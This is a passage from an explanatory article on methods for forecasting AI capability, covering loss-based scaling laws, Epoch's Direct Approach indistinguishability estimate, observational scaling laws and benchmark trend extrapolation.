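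Outsiders may soon be able to test gw's explanation that OpenAI's loss is falling at this rate because of research accumulated in 2024 and 2025. That backlog will eventually be used up, so the explanation will become much less convincing if the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year through 2027.

#### The missing jump in ability

Neither the ECI nor METR's own index has a matching break, which is surprising because, as METR's researchers point out, a base model's loss is probably related to at least some aspects of intelligence. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

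A forecaster who had used OpenAI's earlier models to convert loss into AECI points would have overestimated later gains by more than three times. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 imply a gain of 10 points for a 0.028 drop in loss. At that rate, a drop of 0.156 a year would add about 56 points a year. OpenAI's models gained about 27 points from o3 in April 2025 to Astra in November 2026, or 17 a year.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that researchers still disagree about what the mismatch means. METR's suggestion about longer written answers may explain it, but a forecaster would then have to predict both future models' loss and how well those models use such answers.

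### The direct approach and the irreducible loss

Some forecasts use the scaling law for more than ranking models. In *The Direct Approach* (2023), published by Epoch AI, Barnett and Besiroglu used it to estimate how much compute it would take to train a model that could do a person's intellectual work. They reasoned that if nobody can distinguish a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model can probably do the scientist's job. They treated the result as an upper bound, since automating the work may take less compute than imitating it so closely.

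The method starts from the fact that a model's loss has two parts:

L = H + excess loss

H is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor. When an ideal judge reads human-written text, the excess loss is the average evidence it gains per token, in nats, that a person wrote the text and not the model. To reach odds of 99 to 1, the judge needs ln 99, or about 4.6 nats, which would take about 46 tokens at an excess loss of 0.1.

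People are much worse judges than this, so Barnett and Besiroglu included a factor for how much more text a person needs. Suppose the factor is 50 and a paper has 10,000 tokens. For a person to need the whole paper, the excess loss has to fall to 4.6 × 50 / 10,000, or 0.023 nats per token.

To find the compute for that, the forecaster has to assume that the scaling law's irreducible loss E equals H. The excess loss is then A/N^α + B/D^β, and the compute estimate depends heavily on the constants. At 20 tokens per parameter, the 2022 constants give about 5 × 10^30 operations. The 2024 constants, which Barnett and Besiroglu helped to derive from the same experiments, give about 3 × 10^28, nearly 200 times less.

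The assumption that E equals H is also questionable. E is extrapolated far beyond the small models used to fit the curve, and it includes any loss that more scale would not remove, such as loss from a context too short to hold the relevant information. If H were 0.03 below E, a model following the law could not reach an excess loss of 0.023 with any amount of compute. Better recipes could also lower E itself, and adjusting effective compute would not capture that change.

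Token length matters less here than in a simple comparison of losses. If tokens are 5% longer, the excess loss per token rises by 5%, but the paper contains about 5% fewer tokens, so the total evidence stays the same. The forecaster still has to take E and H from the same tokenizer and text.

Post-training also weakens the link. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving a problem, whether or not its answer looks as if a person wrote it. A model could therefore do useful research long before it passed this test. The upper bound can still hold, but it is a poor guide to when the research will begin.

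### Forecasting ability without loss

Forecasters can also leave loss out. Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, used the published benchmark scores of roughly 100 public models instead of training their own. They found that a few underlying factors explain most of the variation in scores across benchmarks. Within a model family, each factor rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

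S = θ log C + ν

S is the model's score on the factor. The constants θ and ν differ between model families, so a developer with better data or a better recipe can get a higher score from the same compute. A second formula, an S-curve, turns the factors into a score on a harder task. Ruan and colleagues could predict some of GPT-4's performance as an agent this way from weaker models and simpler benchmarks.

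The calculation doesn't involve a tokenizer, because benchmark scores measure whether answers are right and aren't divided by a number of tokens. But the method assumes that θ and ν stay the same within a model family, and that ordinary benchmarks cover what the harder task requires. Reasoning models cast doubt on the first assumption, since OpenAI's scores jumped without a comparable change in pretraining.

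A simpler method is to predict accuracy on a single benchmark directly from compute. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski et al., 2025) found that the negative logarithm of accuracy followed a power law in compute when the number of tokens per parameter was fixed. For example, 60% accuracy gives a value of 0.51. If ten times the compute halved that to 0.26, accuracy would rise to about 77%. The paper reports that this method predicted larger models' accuracy better than estimating loss first, because errors in the loss estimate carry over into the accuracy estimate.

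Krajewski and colleagues trained their own models, with up to 17 billion parameters, so they knew the compute exactly and controlled the training recipe. Outsiders studying a closed developer have neither advantage. Their compute estimate may be too high, as Anthropic says estimates for its own models often are. Leaving loss out of the calculation doesn't correct that error. The fit also fails if the tasks that matter are too hard for any of the small models to solve.

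Patel and Han used the same approach in a more recent experiment. They assumed that relatively easy multiple-choice questions are a good measure of progress, and that improvements found in small runs carry over to large ones.

Forecasters can avoid estimating either compute or loss by extending the trend in an index such as the ECI. They need only scores and release dates, but have to assume that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same rate. The trend may also mostly reflect one company's progress. nostalgebraist argues that the industry's apparent acceleration in 2024 was really OpenAI's, since OpenAI's models held most of the top scores afterwards. Anyone who applied that trend to Anthropic would have expected Anthropic to accelerate more than a year before it did.
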